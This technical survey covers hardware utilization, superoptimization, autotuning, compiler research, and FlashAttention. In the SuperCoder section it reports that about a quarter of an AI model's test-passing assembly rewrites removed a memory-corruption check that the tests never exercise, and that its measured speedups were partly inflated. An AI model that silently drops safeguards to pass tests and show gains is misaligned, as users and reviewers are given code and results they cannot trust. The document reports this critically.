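A run at 40 percent MFU can become at most 2.5 times faster without changing the arithmetic it does. The realistic limit is about 2.0 times, because an H100 can achieve only about 80 percent of its official peak in matrix multiplication. By the same reasoning, the *Deep Ignorance* run could become only 1.4 times faster.

Like the bounds for single programs, this limit holds only if the precision and the method stay the same. Jiang and colleagues reported that MegaScale achieved 1.34 times the MFU of Megatron-LM, a widely used training system, but some of that gain came from changing the method the model uses, for example by letting each token attend only to nearby ones.

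The limit is almost uninformative for work that needs little arithmetic. Recommendation models, for example, spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured an MFU of 1.43 percent for one of them, which would allow a 70-fold speedup if arithmetic were the only constraint. Actual gains are much smaller. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) adapted Meta's recommendation models to AMD's GPUs and trained them up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port of the NVIDIA version. Part of that speedup came from revising the models.

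MFU figures can also be wrong, because somebody has to work out the FLOPs per token for each type of model. One of the 608 NVIDIA jobs reported an MFU of 54 percent, while the chips' counters showed 26 percent. The training software had counted FLOPs as if the experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model shortened these lists to 512 first. With the correct count, MFU was 18 percent.

MFU also depends on which peak rate is used to calculate it. During a long run on 6,144 GPUs, NVIDIA's engineers sometimes switched from a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit only. The GPUs did about as many FLOPs per second as before, but MFU rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display is not a substitute for MFU because, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out, it can stay high while the arithmetic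 units wait for memory.

### Why generating text leaves arithmetic units idle

A trained language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read from memory all the weights the model uses. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB in 16-bit form. An H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read them but only 0.016 milliseconds to do the 16 billion FLOPs each token requires, so even a perfect program would leave the arithmetic units idle more than 99 percent of the time.

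Batching recovers part of this by generating the next token for many conversations at the same time, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But the chip also has to read each conversation's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, and conversations with different texts can't share these results. In this model the cache takes 131 kB per token, or 1.07 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens.

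The table shows the best speeds an H100's memory bandwidth would allow. The first two rows ignore the cache, which is small for short conversations. The MFU in the last two rows includes attention, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts as 4 × layers × width × text length operations per generated token.

| Conversations at once | Length of each | Data read per step (GB) | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second | MFU |
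|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 16 | 4.8 | 209 | 0.3% |
| 32 | short | 16 | 4.8 | 6,700 | 11% |
| 32 | 8,192 tokens | 50 | 15.0 | 2,130 | 4.4% |
| 59 | 8,192 tokens | 79 | 23.7 | 2,490 | 5.1% |

For short conversations, a batch of 32 produces 32 times as many tokens as a single conversation in the same time. 59 long conversations nearly fill the GPU's 80 GB of memory, and MFU is still only 5 percent. A program at this speed is already reading memory as fast as the chip allows, so the low MFU doesn't mean it could run 20 times faster. For text generation, memory bandwidth use is therefore a better measure than MFU.

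Processing a user's input is much more efficient than generating a reply, because the model can process all the input tokens together. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports 76 percent MFU for large batches of input on 64 TPUs, with a model of 540 billion weights. In a chat setting, the same model took 1.9 seconds to process 64 new tokens and generate 64 more. Generation took almost all of that time, at 29 milliseconds per token.

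Speculative decoding uses some of the idle arithmetic capacity. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. Beam has a helper model that predicts seven tokens at a time. In Reflection's tests, each pass yielded 4.1 to 5.9 tokens on average, and generation became 2.0 to 3.0 times faster for a single request. The speedup was largest for mathematics problems and smallest for open-ended conversation. With 32 requests at once, generation was 1.9 to 2.75 times faster, probably because batching had already used some of the spare capacity.

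### Ordinary software in data centers

Most software in data centers runs on ordinary processors and does little floating-point arithmetic, so MFU doesn't apply. Researchers instead sample what the processors are doing and add up the time by function. The best-known study, *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer* (Darago, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2015), covered more than 20,000 Google machines over three years, which ran thousands of different applications.

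Individual applications had no significant hotspots, according to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium (2015), so an engineer could not speed one up much by rewriting a single function. But a few low-level functions that many applications share took nearly a third of all processor cycles, including copying data in memory, allocating memory, compression and serialization (converting data into a form that a program can send to another machine). The researchers call this overhead the "datacenter tax".

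The makeup of the tax varies by application. *Offloading Data Center Tax* (Revankar, Renganathan and Wariah, 2025) profiled MongoDB, a widely used database, in a simulated social network. At high load, networking took 26 percent of the cycles, memory allocation 6 percent and compression 2 percent. Copying and serialization together took less than 1 percent. The paper counted memory allocation as networking whenever a network operation caused it, so the figures for the smaller categories may be too low.

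Some of this tax is unavoidable, because a distributed system has to send and store data. The tax's share of cycles is an upper limit on what better versions of these functions could save.

Machine-learning frameworks are inefficient in a different way, because they include code that a given job never uses. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, built a tool that records which GPU kernels and CPU functions a job uses and deletes the rest from the framework's files, along with code for other types of GPU. Across four frameworks and ten workloads, they found that 75 percent of the GPU code and 72 percent of the CPU code was unnecessary for the job.

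These percentages measure file contents, not running time. Code that never runs does no arithmetic, but loading it takes time and memory. Removing it reduced peak GPU memory use by up to 69.6 percent and running time by up to 44.6 percent. The time saved probably comes mostly from loading, so it should matter for short jobs but hardly at all for a training run that lasts weeks.

### How a faster part affects the whole

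Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup from improving one part of a program. Suppose the whole program takes 1 unit of time, and one part accounts for a share p of it. If that part becomes s times faster, it takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speedup is therefore

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

The speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), however large s becomes. If the datacenter tax takes 30 percent of the cycles, doubling the speed of all its functions would make the fleet 1.18 times faster, and eliminating them entirely would make it 1.43 times faster. A routine that takes 0.1 percent of the time isn't worth much attention even if it could run a thousand times faster, because speeding it up would save less than 0.1 percent of the total time.

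Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) provides an example of Amdahl's law. It describes a coding agent that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the versions that score best in automatic tests. The agent made a matrix multiplication kernel 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. The fraction of training time saved is p × (1 − 1/s), where p is the kernel's original share of training time and s is its speedup. With s = 1.23, the kernel's share was about 5.3 percent. If "23 percent faster" instead means that the kernel took 23 percent less time, its share was about 4.3 percent. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5 percent.

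AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of the FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5 percent faster. Google DeepMind doesn't report how much this speeds up a whole model. If attention took 10 percent of the running time, a 32.5 percent speedup would cut the total running time by about 2.5 percent.

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which continuously recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. That is a smaller percentage than the 1 percent saved in Gemini's training, but it is worth more because it applies to the whole fleet.

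Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent cut by 20 percent the amount of data that Spanner, Google's large distributed database, writes to storage for each byte users ask it to save. The agent also suggested compiler strategies that make software take up nearly 9 percent less storage space. Neither figure is a speedup, and writing less data makes a program faster only if the program was waiting for storage.

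Some of Google's customers reported far larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up its molecular simulation models about fourfold. By Amdahl's law, the improved parts must have taken at least half of the original running time at Klarna and at least three quarters at Schrödinger. Both companies' programs had probably been tuned less than Gemini's kernels. Klarna's model also improved in quality, so the new version may not do the same computation as the old one.

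The law assumes that the parts of a program run one after another. In AI training they often overlap, so speeding up one part may save no time. Wongpanich and colleagues give the example of a job whose TPUs wait for an ordinary processor to supply data. If a better compiler shortens the TPUs' work, they wait longer for data, and the job takes as long as before.

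## Searching for faster machine code: superoptimization

A compiler improves a program by applying a fixed list of transformations that its developers wrote, which doesn't guarantee the fastest possible machine code. In the MIT matrix example, choosing vector instructions by hand nearly doubled the speed the compiler had reached. Superoptimization instead searches possible programs for the fastest one equivalent to a given piece of code.

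A superoptimizer starts from a short sequence of machine instructions, usually taken from a compiler's output. It generates candidate replacements, runs each one on a few test inputs, and discards those that give a wrong answer, which most do almost immediately. A solver (a program that settles logical questions automatically) then tries to prove that each remaining candidate gives the same result as the original on every possible input. The superoptimizer keeps the fastest proved candidate, usually comparing estimated running times because timing every candidate would take too long.

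### A worked example: the sign of a number

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) gave the method its name. The paper's main example is a function that returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A Sun workstation's C compiler turned this function into nine instructions. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps.

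The four instructions use two registers (storage slots inside the processor) and the carry flag, a bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction carried or borrowed past the top bit. Register A starts with the input, and register B can start with any value.

| Instruction | Result to follow | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to itself | carry flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
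| Subtract B and the carry from B | B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace A with 0 − A − carry | carry flag | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add B and the carry to B | B | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The top bit of a number marks it as negative, and the first instruction doubles the number to push that bit into the carry flag. The second replaces the contents of B with minus the carry. The third sets the carry flag for every input except zero, and the fourth combines the two results. Massalin looked for the shortest program and gives no running times, but notes that avoiding jumps can save a lot of time on some processors.

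### Why exhaustive search stops at short sequences

Massalin's program tried sequences of one instruction, then two, and so on, at 50,000 per second. Reaching 12 instructions took several hours, and only with a small part of the instruction set. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) puts that part at 10 to 15 operations. Even ten operations form a trillion sequences of length 12, before counting the choice of registers. Testing them all would have taken more than seven months, so the program skipped any sequence containing a part that a shorter sequence could replace.

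With a full instruction set, the search stops much earlier. Bansal and Aiken's *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006) allowed nearly all of the about 300 operations of Intel's x86 processors, which gave 5,453 possible instructions after limiting the registers and constants. Their program tested about 500,000 sequences per second, skipping sequences that differed only in the names of registers or constants, and instructions with a faster equivalent. The last two rows of the table extend their counts by multiplying by 5,453 and by 2,600, the growth from length 2 to length 3.

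| Length | All sequences | Time to test | Sequences left after skipping | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,453 | 0.01 seconds | 644 | 0.001 seconds |
| 2 | 29 million | 1 minute | 1.2 million | 2.4 seconds |
| 3 | 162 billion | 3.8 days | 3.1 billion | 1.7 hours |
| 4 | 880 trillion | 56 years | 8 trillion | 6 months |
| 5 | 4.8 quintillion | 306,000 years | 21 quadrillion | 1,300 years |

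Bansal and Aiken stopped at replacements of three instructions. A few hundred processors could search replacements of four instructions in a day, but five instructions would take thousands of times more work.

### Passing tests and proving equivalence

Massalin's first version compared programs by exact logic and checked only about 40 per second. The later version relied on tests alone, and Massalin found no wrong programs when checking the survivors by hand. In Bansal and Aiken's work, however, some candidates passed all 18 test inputs (all zeros, all ones and 16 random inputs) but failed the proof.

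Suppose the original code checks whether one 32-bit number is exactly one more than another. Random inputs satisfy this about once in four billion tries, and the all-zeros and all-ones inputs don't satisfy it. A program that always returns false would therefore almost certainly pass all 18 tests.

A solver rules out such errors without trying every input. It turns both sequences into logical formulas over the bits of the input and looks for an input on which their outputs differ. If it proves that none exists, the sequences are equivalent. If it finds one, the superoptimizer can add that input to its tests to reject similar mistakes sooner.

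A proof that two pieces of code are equivalent can be wrong if it relies on an incorrect description of the processor. Liu, Mada and Regehr (2023) wrote formal descriptions of 165 vector operations for their superoptimizer, *Minotaur*, and random testing then found 11 cases in which the descriptions gave wrong results. Optimized code may also have to meet requirements other than equivalence. *EPSO* (2025) optimizes BPF programs, which run inside an operating system's kernel, and has to check separately that each new version obeys the kernel's safety rules.

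Loops are the main obstacle to automatic proofs because a loop can run any number of times, and the formula has to cover every case. Most superoptimizers therefore accept only code without loops, or work on the loop-free pieces inside a loop.

### Random search

Schkufza and colleagues gave up on trying every sequence. Their superoptimizer, STOKE, makes random changes to a program, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them, and scores each version:

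cost = number of wrong output bits on the tests + estimated running time

STOKE also adds a penalty for crashes and similar faults to a program's score, where lower is better. It always accepts a change that lowers the score. It accepts a change that raises the score with probability e^(−0.1 × increase), which is 37 percent for an increase of 10 and 0.7 percent for an increase of 50. The search can therefore pass through worse programs on the way to a better one. STOKE can run almost 500,000 tests per second but fewer than 100 proofs, so it sends the solver only candidates that pass every test.

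Counting the wrong bits in a program's output helps the search measure its progress, but a useless program can have few wrong bits. For example, rounding a number up to the next power of two gives an answer with a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. STOKE failed to build the rounding function from scratch, along with two others in a set of 25 short bit-manipulation programs.

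STOKE's best-known success is a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL. The widely used C compiler gcc, at its high optimization setting -O3, split one large multiplication into four smaller ones. STOKE found an 11-instruction version that uses a single multiplication. It ran 1.6 times as fast as the compiler's code and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. No series of small improvements leads from the compiler's code to STOKE's version, so STOKE had to start from random instructions.

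STOKE's code was slower than gcc's on a loop that doubles every number in a linked list. STOKE could optimize only the body of the loop, so its version stored a pointer in memory and reloaded it on every pass. gcc analyzed the whole loop and kept the pointer in a register.

### Turning discoveries into compiler rules

Running a search every time someone compiles a program is usually too slow. Liu and colleagues' superoptimizer, Minotaur, took 39 hours on a 20-core machine to compile part of SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmark programs. The ordinary compiler took three minutes. *PrediPrune* (2025) reports a similar time, about 37 hours, for Souper, an older superoptimizer.

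Reusing a stored discovery takes very little time. With its earlier results saved, Minotaur was only 3 percent slower than the ordinary compiler. Stored replacements also work in other programs. Bansal and Aiken built their table from an older SPEC collection, and it provided 97 percent of the replacements their system could make in the Firefox browser.

Compiler developers can also write the discoveries into the compiler. Granlund and Kenner (1992) did this for gcc in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*. In *Souper*, Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe the same practice for Microsoft's C++ compiler and for LLVM, a compiler framework that many programming languages share. Souper found about 7,900 distinct improvements in LLVM's own code. Applying them automatically made the Clang compiler 4.4 percent smaller but about 2 percent slower, and the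 researchers could not explain the slowdown.

Each discovery fits only one pattern of instructions, with particular constants and number sizes, as *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) points out. Someone has to work out the general rule behind it, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) uses language models to do this. Language models can also find the missed improvements. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Missed Peephole Optimizations* (2025), different models together found 22 of 25 known cases in LLVM, while Souper found 15.

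Some of the missed cases are simple. To check whether x − y is greater than zero, LLVM subtracted the two numbers and compared the result with zero, although comparing x with y directly gives the same answer. Minotaur found the shortcut, and LLVM's developers have since added it.

On an Intel processor, Minotaur made GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, 7.3 percent faster on average than it was when compiled with LLVM 18 at -O3. The test used GMP's portable C version, which is slower than its handwritten assembly code. The gain was 2.2 percent for libYUV, an image library that Google had already tuned heavily, and 1.5 percent for the SPEC benchmarks. LLVM 18 already contained many of Souper's discoveries, so these gains came on top of an earlier round of superoptimization.

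### Equality saturation and tensor programs

Ordinary compilers apply one rewrite after another, and an early rewrite can prevent a better one. For example, (a × 2) ÷ 2 equals a if nothing overflows, but a compiler may replace the multiplication with a faster bit shift and then fail to cancel it with the division.

Equality saturation keeps every version of a program that its rewrite rules produce. It stores them in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions and shares their common parts, so a huge number of programs fit in little space. The optimizer applies its rules until they produce nothing new or it reaches a limit, and only then picks the version it estimates to be fastest. According to *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026), Denali was the first superoptimizer built on this kind of rewriting. If the rules are correct, every version in the e-graph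 is equivalent to the original, so no separate proof is needed. But the search can find only programs that the rules can produce. Schkufza and colleagues doubt that an expert would have thought to write the rule needed to produce STOKE's multiplication routine.

Researchers have applied the same ideas to tensor programs, the networks of array operations that make up an AI model. TASO, which Jia and colleagues presented in 2019, generates small combinations of operations, finds pairs that give the same output on random inputs, and proves them equivalent from basic properties of the operations. Neural networks optimized with TASO ran up to 2.8 times faster than they did in existing frameworks. In 2021, Yang and colleagues presented TENSAT, which replaced TASO's search with equality saturation. It produced networks up to 16 percent faster than TASO's and took far less time to search.

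Mirage, by Wu and colleagues, also searches inside the kernels, where it considers different ways to divide the work among the parts of a GPU. It can create new fused kernels instead of only rearranging existing ones, and in the best cases its programs ran about three times as fast as those from existing systems. Mirage checks that a new program is equivalent to the original by running random tests in whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime, which has no rounding errors. For the kinds of programs it supports, the chance of accepting a wrong one is provably small.

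These are maximum gains, so they can't be compared directly with Minotaur's averages. But tensor programs can also be sped up more, since fusion accounted for much of the possible speedup in KernelBench's sequences of operations.

### Machine learning as the search method

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in 2023, treats writing machine code as a game. It learns to build correct, fast programs one instruction at a time through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Its best-known results are routines that sort three, four or five items. They made C++'s standard sorting function up to 70 percent faster for short lists but only about 1.7 percent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The gain is smaller for long lists because the function spends most of its time repeatedly splitting them into smaller parts.

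*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used language models to speed up longer programs, including ones with loops. Its benchmark consists of programming-contest solutions averaging 130 lines of assembly code, the readable form of machine code. The models receive each C program and the assembly that gcc -O3 produces from it, and must write faster assembly. The best of 23 existing models, Claude Opus 4, averaged a speedup of 1.43, but only 51.5 percent of its programs passed the tests.

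The researchers then trained a small model with 7 billion weights on 7,872 of these programs. Its reward was the measured speedup if the new program passed every test and zero otherwise. On 200 other programs, training raised the share of new versions that passed every test from 61.4 to 95.0 percent, and the average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46 times, with a median of 1.35. Taking the best of eight attempts raised the average to 1.93 times. By comparison, gcc's optimizations made these programs 2.65 times faster than unoptimized code.

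An average speedup of 1.46 over a mature compiler is large, but random variation in timing, among other things, may inflate it. Wei and colleagues count a failed or slower program as a speedup of exactly 1, since a user could keep the original. If a rewrite is really no faster than the original, timing variation can therefore raise the average but not lower it. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which identical programs, timed against each other, showed an average "speedup" of 1.12. Wei and colleagues reduced this error by averaging ten runs.

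The rewritten programs also may not do everything the originals did. About a quarter of Claude's successful rewrites removed a check for certain kinds of memory corruption, and ordinary test inputs never trigger that check. In another case, Claude used a single instruction to replace a loop that counts the 1 bits in a number. Some early 64-bit x86 processors lack that instruction, and by default gcc produces code that runs on all of them. Part of the speedup may therefore come from giving up protection or compatibility, which a different compiler setting could also do.

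SuperCoder still depends on the compiler. When it received only the C program, it produced no assembly code that could be turned into a working program.

### Proofs written by AI agents

Ye and colleagues had AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write both the faster program and the proof that it is equivalent to the original. They used Lean, a language for programs and proofs in which a small, trusted checker verifies every step. The agents can write their own proofs about how loops and recursive functions behave, so the method is not restricted to short, loop-free code.

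For 156 of 189 small functions, the agents produced faster versions that were proved correct. The geometric mean speedup was 1.85×, but the median was only 1.12×. A few very large gains, mostly from better algorithms, raised the mean. For example, one original function found the longest increasing subsequence of a list of n numbers by trying up to 2ⁿ combinations, while the agent's version needed about n² steps.

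The researchers also had agents translate real applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. In 17 of these translations, the agents rewrote 92 functions, which became 1.86 times faster on average. The applications as a whole became only 1.12 times faster. Amdahl's law implies that the rewritten functions had taken up roughly a quarter of the running time.

Even that gain was measured against a slow baseline. The optimized Lean applications beat the original programs in only 3 of 51 test scenarios, and on average the originals were almost seven times as fast as the optimized versions. The experiment shows that AI agents can prove substantial rewrites correct, but it did not make the original software faster.

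### How close compilers come to the best code

The table compares speedups on small pieces of code with those on whole programs or libraries.

| Superoptimizer | Baseline | Small pieces | Whole programs or libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Aiken | gcc -O2 | 1.7 to 10 | 1.01 to 1.05 |
| Bansal and Aiken | Intel's compiler | similar | under 1.01 |
| STOKE, OpenSSL multiplication | gcc -O3 | 1.6 | – |
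| Minotaur, SPEC | LLVM 18 -O3 | – | 1.015 |
| Minotaur, GMP | LLVM 18 -O3 | – | 1.073 |
| SuperCoder | gcc -O3 | – | 1.46 (contest programs) |
| Ye and colleagues | translations into Lean | 1.86 | 1.12 |

The gains are smaller in whole programs mainly because most of the running time is spent outside the improved pieces of code. Researchers also tend to demonstrate their tools on pieces where a compiler does badly. Some of Bansal and Aiken's largest gains came from vector instructions, which the version of gcc they compared against did not seem to use. Improvements can also interfere with one another. Minotaur evaluates each one separately, and 148 of 2,532 libYUV tests became slower on the Intel processor.

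For short, loop-free pieces of heavily tuned programs, modern compilers seem to come within a few percent of the best code that today's searches can find. Compilers do worse where a special instruction could replace a long calculation, and in programs that few people have tuned. This may be partly why SuperCoder's average is higher.

Most superoptimizers cannot reorganize loops or change how data moves through memory, so a program can have a lot of slack even when a superoptimizer speeds it up only a little. In the MIT example, the fastest known program was ten times as fast as the compiler-optimized C program on all 18 cores, mostly because it divided the matrices into blocks and used vector instructions. Minotaur or STOKE might have found better vector instructions, but neither could have introduced the blocks.

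## Tuning compilers and GPU kernels

Programmers usually decide by hand to divide a matrix into blocks, but they can let software choose the block size. This is an example of autotuning, the automatic search for a program's fastest settings. A programmer lists what may vary, such as block sizes, the order of loops, how many passes of a loop to write out in full (unrolling), or the order in which a compiler applies its optimizations. The autotuner then tries combinations, measures or predicts the speed of each, uses the results to decide what to try next, and keeps the fastest. The best settings depend on the chip's caches and the shape of the data, so programmers have to repeat the search for each chip and often for each input size.

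### A worked example: choosing block sizes

Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication* times the multiplication of two 1920-by-1920 matrices of 32-bit numbers on one core of an AMD processor. At the core's peak rate, this would take 0.22 seconds. Three plain nested loops take 16.7 seconds, even with gcc's optimizations at a high setting. Working in blocks, using vector instructions and writing the inner routine by hand make the program about 50 times faster and bring it to 75 percent of the peak rate.

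Much of this gain comes from moving less data. To calculate one entry of the result, the program needs a row of one matrix and a column of the other, or 2n numbers. A block of b by b entries needs b rows and b columns, or 2bn numbers. There are (n/b)² blocks, so the program moves 2n³/b numbers in total. Doubling the block size halves this amount, as long as the block still fits in the cache.

| Block size b | Data fetched (GB) | Bandwidth needed to run at peak (GB/s) | Room for one block of results |
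|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.6 | 256 | 4 bytes |
| 16 | 3.5 | 16 | 1 kB |
| 64 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 16 kB |
| 240 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 230 kB |
| 960 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 3.7 MB |

The processor's second-level cache holds 512 kB, so a block of 960 would not fit in it.

Real programs use more than one block size because processors have several caches. Algorithmica's program uses three (64, 120 and 240), plus an inner routine that calculates a 6-by-16 block of entries at a time. If each block size can be any of the 32 divisors of 1920, there are 32,768 combinations of block sizes. The inner routine can use any of 30 block shapes that fit in the processor's 16 vector registers. With six possible orders for the block loops and four degrees of unrolling, there are 23.6 million settings in total. Even at 0.3 seconds each, testing them all would take 82 days.

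The core needs ten multiply-adds in progress at once to stay busy, and only nine of the 30 shapes provide that many. Searching only those nine cuts the time from 82 days to 25.

A formula can also mislead if it leaves out a limit. Goto and van de Geijn's *Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication* calculates how much arithmetic a block allows per number moved, and concludes that blocks should be roughly square and fill as much of the cache as possible. On the Pentium 4, however, block size was limited by the processor's short list of recently used memory pages. The processor stalls when it needs a page that isn't on the list. The list covered about 256 kB while the cache held 2 MB, so a block chosen to fill the cache would have been far too large.

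Some effects on a program's speed are easier to measure than to predict. Algorithmica's plain program was about three times slower for matrices of size 1536 than for size 1535. This is because 1536 is a multiple of a large power of two, and at such sizes the entries of a column have to share the same few places in the cache.

### From ATLAS to Triton

ATLAS, a linear algebra library that Whaley and Dongarra presented in 1998, ran its search during installation. It timed many versions of its matrix multiplication on the user's machine and kept the fastest. People still wrote some of the best parts, such as the inner routine in the version that Goto and van de Geijn tested, which was in handwritten assembly code. FFTW, from the same period, calculates Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. A program can build a long transform from shorter ones in many ways. FFTW times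 the alternatives for the length a user needs, so it chooses how to break up the problem as well as which settings to use.

Halide (2013), a language for image processing, separates what a program calculates from its schedule, which is how the work is ordered, split into blocks and divided among cores. Changing the schedule can't change the answer, so a tuner can try thousands of schedules without proving each one correct. OpenTuner (2014) made the search reusable across programs. It runs several search methods on the same problem and gives more trials to those that are finding improvements.

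*TVM* (2018) applied automatic tuning to neural networks on many kinds of chips, a job that had required specialists. It learns from earlier measurements to predict how fast a version will run, so it times only the promising ones. At first, experts had to write a template for each operation, with blanks for the tuner to fill in. *Ansor* (2020) instead generates program structures from general rules. Neural networks ran up to 3.8 times faster with it than with the best existing systems on Intel processors, and up to 1.7 times faster on NVIDIA GPUs.

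Triton (2019) gives the tuner fewer options to test. A programmer writes a GPU kernel in terms of blocks of data, and the compiler arranges the threads and on-chip memory for each block. The tuner then times the kernel with a short list of block sizes and similar settings. PyTorch's compiler now generates Triton kernels.

In *KernelOPT*, Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the Triton kernels that PyTorch's compiler produced for 250 KernelBench problems. The geometric mean speedup was 1.40x for single operations (level 1), 1.15x for short sequences of operations (level 2) and 1.07x for full model architectures such as AlexNet and MiniGPT (level 3). But compiled PyTorch's headroom under the fused bound was about 13 times as large on level 3 as on level 1. KernelOPT keeps the compiler's decisions about which operations to join, as well as every call to NVIDIA's libraries.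 It therefore can't remove the memory traffic between the resulting kernels and library calls, where much of the headroom in longer programs lies.

### Tuning the compiler itself

A compiler transforms a program in a series of steps called passes. Inlining, for example, copies a short function into the places that call it. A pass that simplifies constant expressions can often shorten the copy, but only if it runs after inlining. Ten passes can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and LLVM has many more than ten. Compiler developers therefore choose fixed sequences that work well on average, and a tuner can search for a better one for a particular program.

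Inlining can make a program faster, but too much of it makes the program large. Google's MLGO (2021) replaced LLVM's handwritten inlining rule with a small neural network that learned by trial and reward. It reduced the size of programs, rather than their running time, by up to 7 percent compared with LLVM's own setting for compact code.

Profile-guided optimization starts from a profile, which is a recording of a typical run. Facebook's BOLT (2019) uses one to group the frequently used code in a finished program, so that more of it fits in the instruction cache. This made data-center applications up to 7 percent faster, although Facebook had already arranged their functions using profiles. BOLT also made the gcc and Clang compilers up to 52 percent faster than ordinary builds, but only up to 20 percent faster than builds that had already used a profile. The gain may shrink if people use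 the program differently from the recorded run.

These percentages fit a 1998 estimate by the computer scientist Todd Proebsting that compiler research doubles the speed of programs only once every 18 years. Switching on compiler optimization made standard benchmarks about four times faster, and that gain had taken about 36 years of research, an average of 4 percent a year.

Later figures suggest even slower progress. Optimization made the MIT matrix program 3.3 times faster and SuperCoder's contest programs 2.65 times faster, which works out to 2.0 and 1.6 percent a year over roughly 60 years of research. These are rough figures from a narrow set of programs, but a direct comparison gives a similar result. In 2022, the programmer Arseny Kapoulkine compared two versions of LLVM released about ten years apart. The newer version took twice as long to compile a program, and the resulting code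 usually ran 10 to 20 percent faster, a gain of 1 to 2 percent a year.

### How FlashAttention reduced memory traffic

Software can still have a lot of room for speedup after every individual kernel is well tuned, as the history of attention kernels shows. In attention, a language model calculates for each token three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It multiplies each query by every key to get a row of scores. Softmax then turns each score s into a weight by dividing e^s by the sum of e^s over the whole row. The output is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights.

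For N tokens, the scores form an N-by-N table. With 8,192 tokens and 16-bit numbers, the table takes up 134 MB, while the queries, keys and values together need about 6 MB. Each of a model's many attention heads produces such a table. Standard programs used one kernel to write the scores to main memory, a second to read them and write the weights, and a third to read the weights and combine the values. So a table of this size moved between the chip and main memory four times, however well a tuner had set up each kernel.

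No softmax weight is final until the program has seen the whole row. The program also needs the row's largest score, which it subtracts from every score because e^s could otherwise become too large to store. Online softmax, which dates from 2018, lets the program start computing the output before it has seen the whole row. The program goes through the row in blocks and keeps a running maximum, sum and output. When a block contains a new maximum, the program multiplies the old sum and output by e^(old maximum − new maximum).

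Suppose the first block has scores 1 and 2, with values 10 and 20. The maximum is 2, the sum is e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368, and the output so far is 10 × 0.368 + 20 = 23.68. The next block has a score of 3 and a value of 30. The correction factor is e⁻¹, or 0.368, so the sum becomes 1.368 × 0.368 + 1 = 1.503 and the output becomes 23.68 × 0.368 + 30 = 38.71. Dividing the output by the sum gives 25.75, the same result as applying ordinary softmax to all three scores at once.

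*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used this to fuse all three steps into one kernel. The kernel loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, calculates their scores on the chip, updates the running results and discards the scores. For training, it recalculates the scores in the backward pass. In a test with GPT-2 on an A100, the fused kernel raised the number of FLOPs by 13 percent but cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

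FlashAttention moves less data when the on-chip memory is larger. Ignoring constant factors, standard attention moves N² numbers and FlashAttention moves N²d²/M, where d is the length of each query vector and M is how many numbers fit on the chip. With d = 64 and room for 50,000 numbers, d²/M is about one twelfth. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor for every size of on-chip memory.

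### Four versions on three generations of chips

The first version of FlashAttention reached only 25 to 40 percent of the A100's peak, while good matrix multiplications reached 80 to 90 percent. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) split the work between groups of threads by query instead of by key, so they no longer had to exchange partial results. It could also spread one long text over the whole chip, and it did less arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, because such arithmetic takes the A100 16 times as long per FLOP. There were only four options for the block sizes, which left little for a tuner to do, and Dao picked them by hand.

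On the H100, the same code reached only about a third of the chip's peak speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the loss to the exponentials in softmax. Attention typically needs 512 FLOPs of matrix multiplication for each exponential, but the H100 can do 256 of those FLOPs in the time it takes to calculate one exponential, so the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications. A program that alternates between the two leaves the matrix units idle for a third of the time. The H100 can run both at once, so the FlashAttention-3 kernel calculates the exponentials for one block while it does the matrix multiplications for another.

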